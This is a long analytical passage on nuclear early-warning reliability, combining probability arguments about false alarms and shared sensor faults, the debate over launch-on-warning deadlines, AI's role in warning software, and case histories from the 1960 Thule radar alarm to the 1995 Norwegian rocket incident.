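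Adding a second sensor of the original kind also helps a great deal. If the two err independently, they will both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). When both report an attack, they are right about 50 per cent of the time in peacetime and 99.9 per cent in the crisis. Requiring both reports means missing a few more real attacks, because only 98 per cent trigger both sensors.

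The last row of the table supposes that one false alarm in ten affects both sensors.

| Alarm from | Average time between false alarms | Chance alarm is true, peacetime | Chance alarm is true, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original sensor | 2.7 years | 0.1% | 50% |
| One improved sensor | 270 years | 9% | 99% |
| Two original sensors, independent faults | 2,700 years | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two original sensors, some shared faults | 27 years | 1% | 91% |

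Advocates of better detection can find strong support in these figures. A leader who receives a false alarm every 270 years has far fewer chances to make a fatal mistake than one who receives one every 2.7 years. A government that fears it is already under attack also has good reason to wait if the original sensor reports nothing on a crisis day, because the chance that an attack is under way then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

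However, the figures in the crisis column are correct only if false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in peacetime. If jamming and conventional missile fire raised the original sensor's false-alarm rate to one day in 100, only about 9 per cent of its alarms in the crisis would be true.

### Faults that two sensors share

A shared fault undoes much of the gain from a second sensor. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is:

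P(both false) = P(first false) × P(second false, given that the first is false)

If the sensors are independent, when one gives a false alarm there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other does too. If one false alarm in ten affects both, that chance is 1 in 10, and the sensors falsely agree a hundred times as often. In the crisis, this raises the chance that a double alarm is false from about 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. A president who heard that two sensors agreed could easily overlook the 9 per cent chance that no attack was taking place.

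Improving each sensor separately may not reduce the false alarms that both give together. If engineers removed nine-tenths of the false alarms that affect only one sensor but left the shared ones alone, both sensors would still give a false alarm together about once in 10,000 days, and the crisis figure would remain 91 per cent. Halving the shared faults instead would raise it to 95 per cent. The 80 per cent cut in false satellite tracks would help most if it included tracks that a radar might also appear to confirm.

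Separate sensors can raise the same false alarm when they detect a real rocket. A satellite and a radar could both have correctly tracked the Soviet training missile of March 1980, but their agreement would have shown only that the missile existed, not that it was part of an attack. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of political and military circumstances that AI may lack.

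Shared faults can also arise in the software. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who oversees ground systems for strategic missile warning, told Sodders that FORGE will process all its data centrally, whereas earlier systems kept much of it separate. The Space Force intends to add data from the early-warning radars so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar track. That should make real missiles easier to confirm. But if one program processes both sets of data, a fault in it could make both appear to show a missile, and dual phenomenology would offer no protection unless a separate program also computed the radar track.

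A satellite report can also influence what a radar detects. If the report directs the radar to a small patch of sky, and the radar's software accepts fainter returns there than it would elsewhere, the radar is more likely to detect a real missile but also more likely to mistake noise for one. A mistaken satellite report can therefore make a false radar confirmation more likely, even though the radar takes its own measurement.

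Software that combines intelligence reports with sensor data also creates a risk that leaders will count the same evidence twice. In the example, the crisis raised the odds of attack about a thousandfold before the sensor gave any alarm. Suppose the software has already included the crisis in its calculation and displays a 50 per cent probability of attack. A leader who does not know this may multiply the odds by a thousand again and arrive at 99.9 per cent. To avoid this, the leader needs to know how much of the score comes from the sensors and how much from the political situation.

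Engineers would have difficulty measuring how often faults overlap by waiting for complete false alarms. Even with the shared faults in the table, a pair of sensors would have about a 70 per cent chance of going ten years without a joint false alarm, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the sensors were independent. Engineers could learn more by measuring how often two sensors produce low-level false tracks for the same time and place, because such tracks are much more common.

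### Training data without a nuclear attack

Scharre's objection that nobody has training data for a nuclear war applies to the detection rate in these examples, because no one has measured what share of real nuclear attacks a warning system would detect. The Federation's workshop likewise judged AI to be riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people can do little to oversee it.

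The usual reply is that missile launches and tests supply part of what is missing. A missile's motor produces much the same heat with or without a nuclear warhead. Stengel told Defense News that Northrop trains its software on real-world data and adds new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear. McCorvey's staff, who work beside the operators, have also seen the existing system perform during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

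This answer works well for recognising a single missile, but less well for recognising an attack. A large nuclear strike might involve hundreds of missiles flying close together while the enemy jammed or destroyed sensors. An algorithm can also learn the wrong pattern from tests. If most of the long-range launches in the records came from a few test ranges, it might treat those places as a sign of a real missile and mark a launch from an unfamiliar silo as false.

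Simulation can fill some of the gap, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can generate or use synthetic data. A simulated strike can show whether the software keeps up with several hundred tracks, or whether it merges missiles that fly close together. But software trained on simulations may learn the designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack, which are necessarily guesses.

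The missing nuclear strikes, though, matter less to the risk of a mistaken attack than they first appear to. Suppose the original sensor detected only 50 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent. In the crisis, the chance that an alarm is true would fall from about 50 to 33 per cent, a much smaller change than a tenfold rise in false alarms would cause. The lower detection rate would have a bigger effect on how reassuring a day without an alarm is, reducing the chance of attack only to about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the better sensor.

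Engineers can measure a warning system's false-alarm rate without waiting for a nuclear attack, but they need data from crises as well as calm periods. Recent wars have provided data on many conventional launches. Engineers have much less data from standoffs between nuclear powers, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

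## The view that launch deadlines matter more than automation bias

A false warning of a missile attack is exposed within about half an hour, when no warheads land. Some former officials and analysts therefore think the greatest danger is plans to fire back before then. A leader who believes a false warning can still avoid starting a nuclear war if he waits, but he cannot recall missiles once he has fired them. Better software and more sceptical officers can reduce the number of false warnings leaders believe, but in their view only a longer deadline can keep the rest from leading to war.

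Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for land-based Minuteman missiles who became a researcher at Princeton, made this case for decades. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes him as calling much of the process "quasi-automatic" and comparing it to "going to war by checklist". In this account, an officer's trust in the machine matters mainly because the schedule leaves nobody time to correct it.

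### The half-hour budget

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out a timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket motors |
| 4 | NORAD and Strategic Command report their initial confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect his advisers |
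| 9–10 | Strategic Command's commander briefs him on the threat and his options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | He gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews verify it |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

This leaves the president about seven minutes. The radars confirm the satellite warning only after he has started deliberating. If the radar data arrives at the fifteenth minute, he has two minutes to consider the combined evidence. The first confidence rating, at the fourth minute, comes before any radar reading.

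He may also hear few other opinions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ten other senior people are supposed to join the call, but Blair says that in exercises and real events some have failed to join in time. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks what they think.

Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that the president would have at most ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, which the warning staff, the commanders and the president have to share. NTI subtracts only the time needed to launch, which it puts at two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines. Blair put the launch time for submarines at about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

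Analysts have disagreed about how much time passes between a president's order and a launch. In documents that the National Security Archive published, Cold War analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 1975 that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Blair, a former launch officer, thought a launch took three minutes at most. The 12-minute difference between the longest and shortest estimates is more than the total time Blair's timetable allows the president.

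A missile from a submarine close to the coast would arrive much sooner. Sankaran puts the shortest flights at eight minutes, while Blair gave 12 in his 2007 statement and 15 in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. If warning and briefing still took ten minutes, an eight-minute missile would land before the briefing began. A 15-minute flight would leave the president two minutes for a decision if launching took three, and none if it took five. Staff could save time by leaving out the advisers, but they would lose a check on the warning. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines to escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no warning to act on.

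### Why silos create the pressure

An attacker knows where the silos are. If enough accurate warheads are on their way, a president must fire the land-based missiles or risk losing them. By 1970, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would put several warheads on its large SS-9 missile and be able to destroy the Minuteman force. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, saw three alternatives: acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or "move entirely to sea". He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he conceded that Washington might be forced into it. (The Joint Chiefs defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically during the Cold War.)

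Submarines on patrol reduce the pressure to launch quickly because an attacker cannot easily find them. In Blair's timetable they start firing after the first Russian warheads have exploded, so a president who waits loses many of his land-based missiles but can still retaliate. Bombers also reduce the pressure because commanders can send them up on a doubtful warning and call them back. National Security Council planners noted this around 1960 when they questioned whether to launch missiles on a warning alone.

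The value of waiting can be put roughly. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the additional harm from waiting if it is, and *W* the harm from firing if it is not. Firing makes sense only if:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

In the previous section's example of two sensors with some shared faults, an alarm in a crisis had a 91 per cent chance of being true. At 91 per cent, firing is justified only if losing the chance to fire first would be at least a tenth as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Submarines that can survive an attack make losing that chance less harmful. If the loss would be only a thousandth as bad as a mistaken war, the president should be 99.9 per cent sure before he fires.

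*L* could grow again if submarines became easier to find or if leaders lost the ability to command them. Shanahan warns that AI capable of reliably locating submarines could undermine a state's confidence that it could retaliate, and so encourage it to strike first. A missile fired from close range could also kill the president or cut his communications, and submarines are of little use in retaliation if nobody can order them to fire. Replacing silos with submarines would therefore remove only part of the deadline.

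### Proposals for a longer decision

William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, called in 2016 for the United States to scrap its land-based missiles, partly because a president might fire them on a false alarm. A watch officer had woken Perry with one such false alarm in 1979. In 2007, Perry, Nunn and two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, called in a newspaper article for changing the Cold War posture of deployed weapons to increase warning time.

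In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposed removing launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons from the president's options. He also wanted a command system that could keep working through an attack, which addresses the fear that a leader who waits may never get to give an order. This is probably the most important part of his plan, because without it a promise to wait is least believable when Washington appears to be the target.

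Lowering alert levels, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, would make it physically impossible for a president to launch within seven minutes. But in a crisis, each side may hurry to put its missiles back on alert and fear that the other will finish first. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon made this argument against taking land-based missiles off alert. It is a serious objection to any scheme that either side can reverse quickly, but it does not apply to scrapping the missiles.

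A president could also keep the missiles on alert and decide only after a confirmed nuclear explosion. In 1970 an official review, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, doubted that any president could be sure an attack was in progress without such confirmation. RAND's analysts asked in 1975 whether a launch should require "confirmed reports" that warheads had exploded on American soil. On Blair's timetable, this rule would move the decision from the seventeenth minute to the twenty-seventh at the earliest, when the deadline for saving the silos would have largely passed. Sunlight on cloud or a faulty chip could no longer cause a launch by itself, but the president would have to accept losing many land-based missiles if the attack was real.

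### The case for keeping the option

Defenders of prompt launch reply that it makes an attack less likely. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive", because a Soviet planner would have to allow for his warheads landing on empty silos. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, added that the capability would give a president a choice besides absorbing the attack and retaliating with what was left, though he could also choose to wait.

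This argument depends only on an attacker being uncertain whether the country would launch on warning. RAND's analysts recommended developing the capability but opposed openly declaring the policy. President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but must leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. In principle, a president could privately resolve never to fire before impact without weakening deterrence, since an adversary could not know. But he would have to keep that resolution during a warning, while a general described his options and the minutes remaining.

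Critics doubt that the option can exist without some pressure to use it. One objection inside the Carter administration was that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. Presidents have had much less practice. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) describes a drill on 6 October 1977 in which Carter became the first president to take part in a missile attack conference. The drill simulated a surprise strike, and he may have authorised a simulated retaliatory launch.

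William Odom, an officer on Carter's National Security Council staff, also questioned what a prompt launch would achieve. Its targets would include Soviet silos that had already fired their missiles, and hitting those would do little to protect anyone, even if the warning were true. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. In 1979 he advised cancelling the option, but the administration kept it.

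Both sides are comparing probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping the option to launch on warning creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of launching on a false alarm. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be about equally destructive, the option reduces the total danger only if it lowers the annual chance of attack by more than that. The case for it is strongest if an adversary would seriously consider striking the silos while submarines could still retaliate. That seems unlikely in peacetime, but fear of being struck first could change the adversary's calculation in a crisis.

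A change in American policy would not give leaders elsewhere more time. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia plans to launch a counter-strike on warning of an attack. China is developing faster warning and response systems that outside analysts say could support the same posture for its silo-based missiles, according to IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. But American targeting can affect their deadlines. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that plans to destroy Russian and Chinese forces before they can launch encourage both governments to fire sooner. The Pentagon reportedly wants to put less emphasis on such plans.

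### Current American policy

The Department of Defense's November 2024 report to Congress, *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States*, appears to be the latest formal US statement on launch under attack. The United States keeps the ability to launch during a nuclear attack, but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Under the president's guidance, the department must also keep giving priority to reducing any pressure to launch under attack. Land-based missiles remain on day-to-day alert.

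The wording of the 2024 guidance is close to Reagan's, and it neither requires nor forbids a president to launch early. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert risked accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. Someone worried about false alarms can reasonably welcome the 2024 guidance and still ask what has changed about the seven minutes available for a decision.

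The policy may soon change. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal review because the 2018 one was sufficient (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). By August he spoke of a "relook at the employment guidance" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). The law requires the Pentagon to report on revised guidance before implementing it, but Liang and Flatoff (2026), of the Arms Control Association, caution that the public description may be muted.

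### Would hours be enough to catch a machine's mistake?

People who put deadlines first can accept that automation bias is real. Shanahan thinks compressed time and extreme stress make it worse, so a longer deadline should weaken the bias as well as limit its consequences. With several hours, staff could check with the sensor sites, examine the software and bring in people who had not seen the original label. Even if these checks failed, waiting until the predicted impact time had passed would expose a false report of missiles in flight.

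Other mistaken warnings do not predict a time of impact. Suppose software concludes from satellite images and intercepted messages that an enemy is preparing to attack next month. A quiet week does not refute that conclusion, because the enemy may be waiting. Staff may spend the extra time collecting evidence that the software has selected, or reading several reports that all derive from its first judgment. The Post Office had years to discover that its accounting system was wrong, and went on prosecuting people. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers spent years looking for signs of a Western attack that nobody was preparing.

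Time can even make a false warning seem more credible. If a government disperses its forces because it expects an attack, its adversary may raise its alert level in response. Analysts who see only the adversary's movements could think they confirm the original warning. Because these movements are real, better sensors would detect them accurately and make the mistaken inference look stronger.

Colby considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, the half-hour limit applies to the less likely route to nuclear use, and leaders will more often have days to decide, though they could still be wrong. Shanahan proposes that officials study in advance how AI shapes the intelligence leaders receive, because they may not have time to work this out even in a slow crisis.

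Slow and fast errors can also combine, as when weeks of mistaken intelligence make a president more likely to believe a false missile warning. A rule against firing before a confirmed explosion would still keep him from launching because of the false warning, but it would not protect him from the mistaken intelligence if he were considering a first strike, because there would be no incoming missiles to wait for.

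## Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995

Between 1960 and 1995, at least five serious American, Soviet and Russian alarms indicated attacks that were not taking place. People rejected every one before anyone fired, but they sometimes acted on the warning first. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines because of numbers on a screen that no sensor data supported.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

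On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles on their way, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar, which had entered service only days earlier, was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway.

A radar works out how far away an object is from the time its echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

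A radar's computer calculates the wrong distance if it matches an echo to the wrong pulse. Suppose a radar sends 25 pulses a second (an invented figure) and the moon is 380,000 kilometres away. The echo returns after about 2.53 seconds, when the radar has sent another 63 pulses. If the computer assumes that the echo belongs to the latest pulse, it calculates a delay of about 0.013 seconds and places the object 2,000 kilometres away, where a missile could plausibly be. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that rule-based software often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee, and the moon's echo was one such situation.

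NORAD received the report and went to its highest level of alert, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists account repeated by Gulf News. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that staff quickly understood the report to be false, though it is unclear how long this took. They had little to check it against, because Thule was the first radar of its type and the United States had no working network of warning satellites. In an often-repeated account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack that day unlikely. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

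### Test data on live screens, 1979

By the late 1970s, NORAD's computers combined reports from satellites and several radars. This gave staff more data to check a warning against, but the computers could also introduce errors that no sensor had made. In June 1978 the Pentagon held a seven-minute threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, before NORAD found a computer error in one radar's system. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have detected real missiles first.

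At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel Odom, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The call was about the spent rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar had mistaken for a missile. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. He found the call "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The staff considered starting a different call that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, and Odom thought that, technically, the duty officer should have done so.

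Five weeks later, on 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack meant for testing had reached the live display at NORAD, which automatically passed it to other headquarters. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several headquarters, so it did not look like a local fault.

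Brown described what happened next in a memo to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. But officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's display with their direct sensor data, and within a minute they noticed that the two differed. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing. The warning satellites had detected no launches either.

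Brown told Carter that the threat assessment conference had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes, with three minutes of test data. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without him.

Accounts conflict over how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The New York Times reported only a "low level alert" at missile bases. In a secret memo, Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown had reason to make the system look good, but he was writing in secret to a president who could ask others. The claim that bomber crews boarded their aircraft may have come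 from June 1980, when they certainly did.

The National Security Archive found that NORAD had been testing software on its warning computers and that the simulated attack had moved to the live display, though nobody could reproduce exactly how. Early press reports had instead blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Hart and Goldwater record that a separate test centre began work in September 1980.

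Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether a similar Soviet alarm would not worry Americans. In a memo to the secretary of state, he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him (State Department, 1979).

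### Changing numbers, June 1980

Brown had told Carter that the ban on connecting test computers eliminated any chance of a repeat. He was right about test data, but a faulty chip caused the next false alarms seven months later. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other headquarters a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the other headquarters could see 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, showed none.

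On 28 May 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and displays at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began to investigate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the much longer alarm of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The accounts he compares disagree in places, but the likely sequence is as follows.

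| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | It sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
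| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown assured Carter that the duty officers had known from the start that the alert was probably false, because the boards displaying the computer's output showed nothing from the sensors. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the officers also doubted the alert because the numbers did not change in any order that a real attack would produce, and different headquarters were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220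 land-based missiles had "already impacted", which officers could have disproved by telephoning almost anywhere in the country.

Podvig asks why, in that case, the alarm lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer at the Pentagon had called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", since NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also led Pacific Command's aircraft to take off as a precaution and stay in the air for several hours. Podvig thinks the operators gave random numbers too much weight even though they could see the sensor data, and that their checklists did not cover what to do when they distrusted the machine.

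His criticism of the procedures is convincing, but the evidence that officers believed the screens is weaker. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Brown told Carter that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. An officer would have given the same order whether the warning seemed true or almost certainly false, so the order is weak evidence of automation bias.

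The events of 6 June support this reading. NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error, and that afternoon it succeeded. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Within two minutes the bomber crews were starting their engines again, although everyone involved had reason to suspect the same fault. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first display, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. (US government auditors later wrote that this alarm, too, led to a threat assessment conference. Podvig thinks they were mistaken, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, bears him out.)

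Hart and Goldwater called the order to the crews prudent, since it did not send any aircraft to attack. But it could have alarmed Soviet observers. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet side had safeguards as good as the American ones.

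After the chip failed, NORAD moved to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, though this meant losing some displays it used for detailed assessment. It also stopped using the attack format for test messages. A new screen let staff see what they were sending to the other headquarters, which they previously couldn't do. New programs traced each message through the equipment that composed it and checked that the output matched the input. A check placed only at a point after the faulty chip in the message's path would have missed the error, because it would have confirmed that the wrong number had arrived intact.

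Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. According to a NORAD talking paper from that July, *3/6 June False Indications*, Strategic Air Command would wait until either NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the direct data supported it. This was probably the most important change, because it allowed an officer who doubted the screen to act on his doubt.

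The diagnosis was not quite complete because, as Podvig notes, the chip's insertion of 2s does not explain the false reports of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or six on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A 1982 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past described a congressional finding that obsolete warning computers could still cause false alarms and that the Pentagon had not fixed problems investigators had raised a year earlier. Congressional testimony listed in LegiStorm's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) attributed the false warnings to a bad chip and "lax test procedures".

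Brown also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. After three alarms in ten days, staff could learn to dismiss whatever the computer displayed, which would be algorithm aversion if the repaired system deserved their trust.

### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and then the Pentagon, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three one morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure that the bombers were taking off. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called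 again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

If this account is accurate, a senior American official believed a false warning and was a minute from taking it to the president. It is not certain which warning it was. Gates attributes it to exercise tapes, which points to 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive used in 2012. Brzezinski said in 2013 that the call came on 19 November, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) has nearly the same text as Kimball's article but puts the call straight after the November alarm, with no separate date.

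June seems more likely than November. The alarm of 3 June began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, whereas histories generally place the November alarm in mid-morning, when Brzezinski would have been awake. The number 2,200 also contains only 2s and 0s, like most of the chip's false counts, though 250 does not. Odom was also listening on the night of the June alarm, and wrote of the conference, "I monitored the call last night – Eerie".

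The date of the call helps show who believed the computers. If it came in June, NORAD had reported that its sensors showed no attack about half an hour before Brzezinski, the president's closest security adviser, prepared to ring Carter. The duty officers would then have rejected the warning, while Brzezinski, two or three conversations away from the sensor data, accepted it.

### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

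The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Just after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, high clouds reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor, and the software reported a launch. Screens in a bunker south of Moscow showed one missile, then four more, and the system rated the warning's reliability as the highest possible.

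The false alarm was especially dangerous that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet intelligence officers were searching for signs of a surprise attack under a programme called RYAN. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction.

Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and that he also had a gut feeling. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. In 2013 he told the BBC that the warning had passed nearly 30 levels of checks, which seemed hard to believe in the circumstances. Staff who watched the satellite's picture had seen no missile, but the rules required him to rely on the computer. He put the chance that the alarm was false at about even, and became sure only some 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

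Kania calls Petrov's decision "a guess and gut instinct", but his reasoning about the number of missiles deserves more credit. Suppose an officer thinks that an alarm is as likely to be true as false, that one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show about that many. If the alarm shows about five missiles, the odds of a real attack fall from even to 0.01 / 0.5, or 1 to 50, which is a chance of about 2 per cent.

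The estimated chance that the alarm is real depends heavily on what the officer expects an attack to look like. If he thinks one attack in four would open with a handful of missiles aimed at the leadership, the chance is 33 per cent. Soviet leaders feared such a strike, and later built a semi-automatic launch system, Perimeter, partly in response. Petrov's rule of doubting small attacks would also not have exposed the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, which showed an attack as large as a real one.

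It is hard to say how much depended on Petrov. He could not launch anything, and his superiors could still have waited for the ground radars, which later detected no missiles. Podvig credits Petrov's reasoning but says the story is "a bit more complicated" than the usual version. Petrov believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. If so, Soviet generals would have received an apparently confirmed warning with perhaps 15 minutes left.

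Soviet engineers reportedly revised the software and later compared the satellites' data with data from another satellite in geostationary orbit. A satellite at a different angle is unlikely to catch the same reflection.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected and tracked it correctly, but in the first minutes of flight the rocket could look like a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack, so a small number of missiles, which had reassured Petrov, could be a reason for alarm.

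Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never got to the radar's crew. Their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. His nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch, was switched on, and he conferred with his defence minister and the head of the General Staff. Officers followed the track until they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that this took about eight minutes, only a few minutes short of the deadline for a response.

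Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some analysts regard this as one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, because it is the only publicly known case in which a false alarm led a head of state to confer about a launch. Sceptics reply that relations between Russia and the United States were good, that one rocket was weak evidence of an attack, and that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had a motive to appear in command. His account shows that the warning reached him, but not that he believed it. The more dramatic versions remain unproven without Russian records of what his officers advised.

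Afterwards, Russia and Norway changed how they passed on notice of launches. More accurate detection would not have prevented this alarm, because the radar had worked correctly.

### What a record of caught alarms can show

Staff had different evidence in each case, and no single check would have been enough for all of them.

| Alarm | Did other sensors contradict it in time? | Did the attack look implausible? |
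|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Few others existed | Yes, with Khrushchev in New York |
| November 1979 | Yes, within a minute | No |
| June 1980 | Yes, from the start | Yes, the numbers kept changing |
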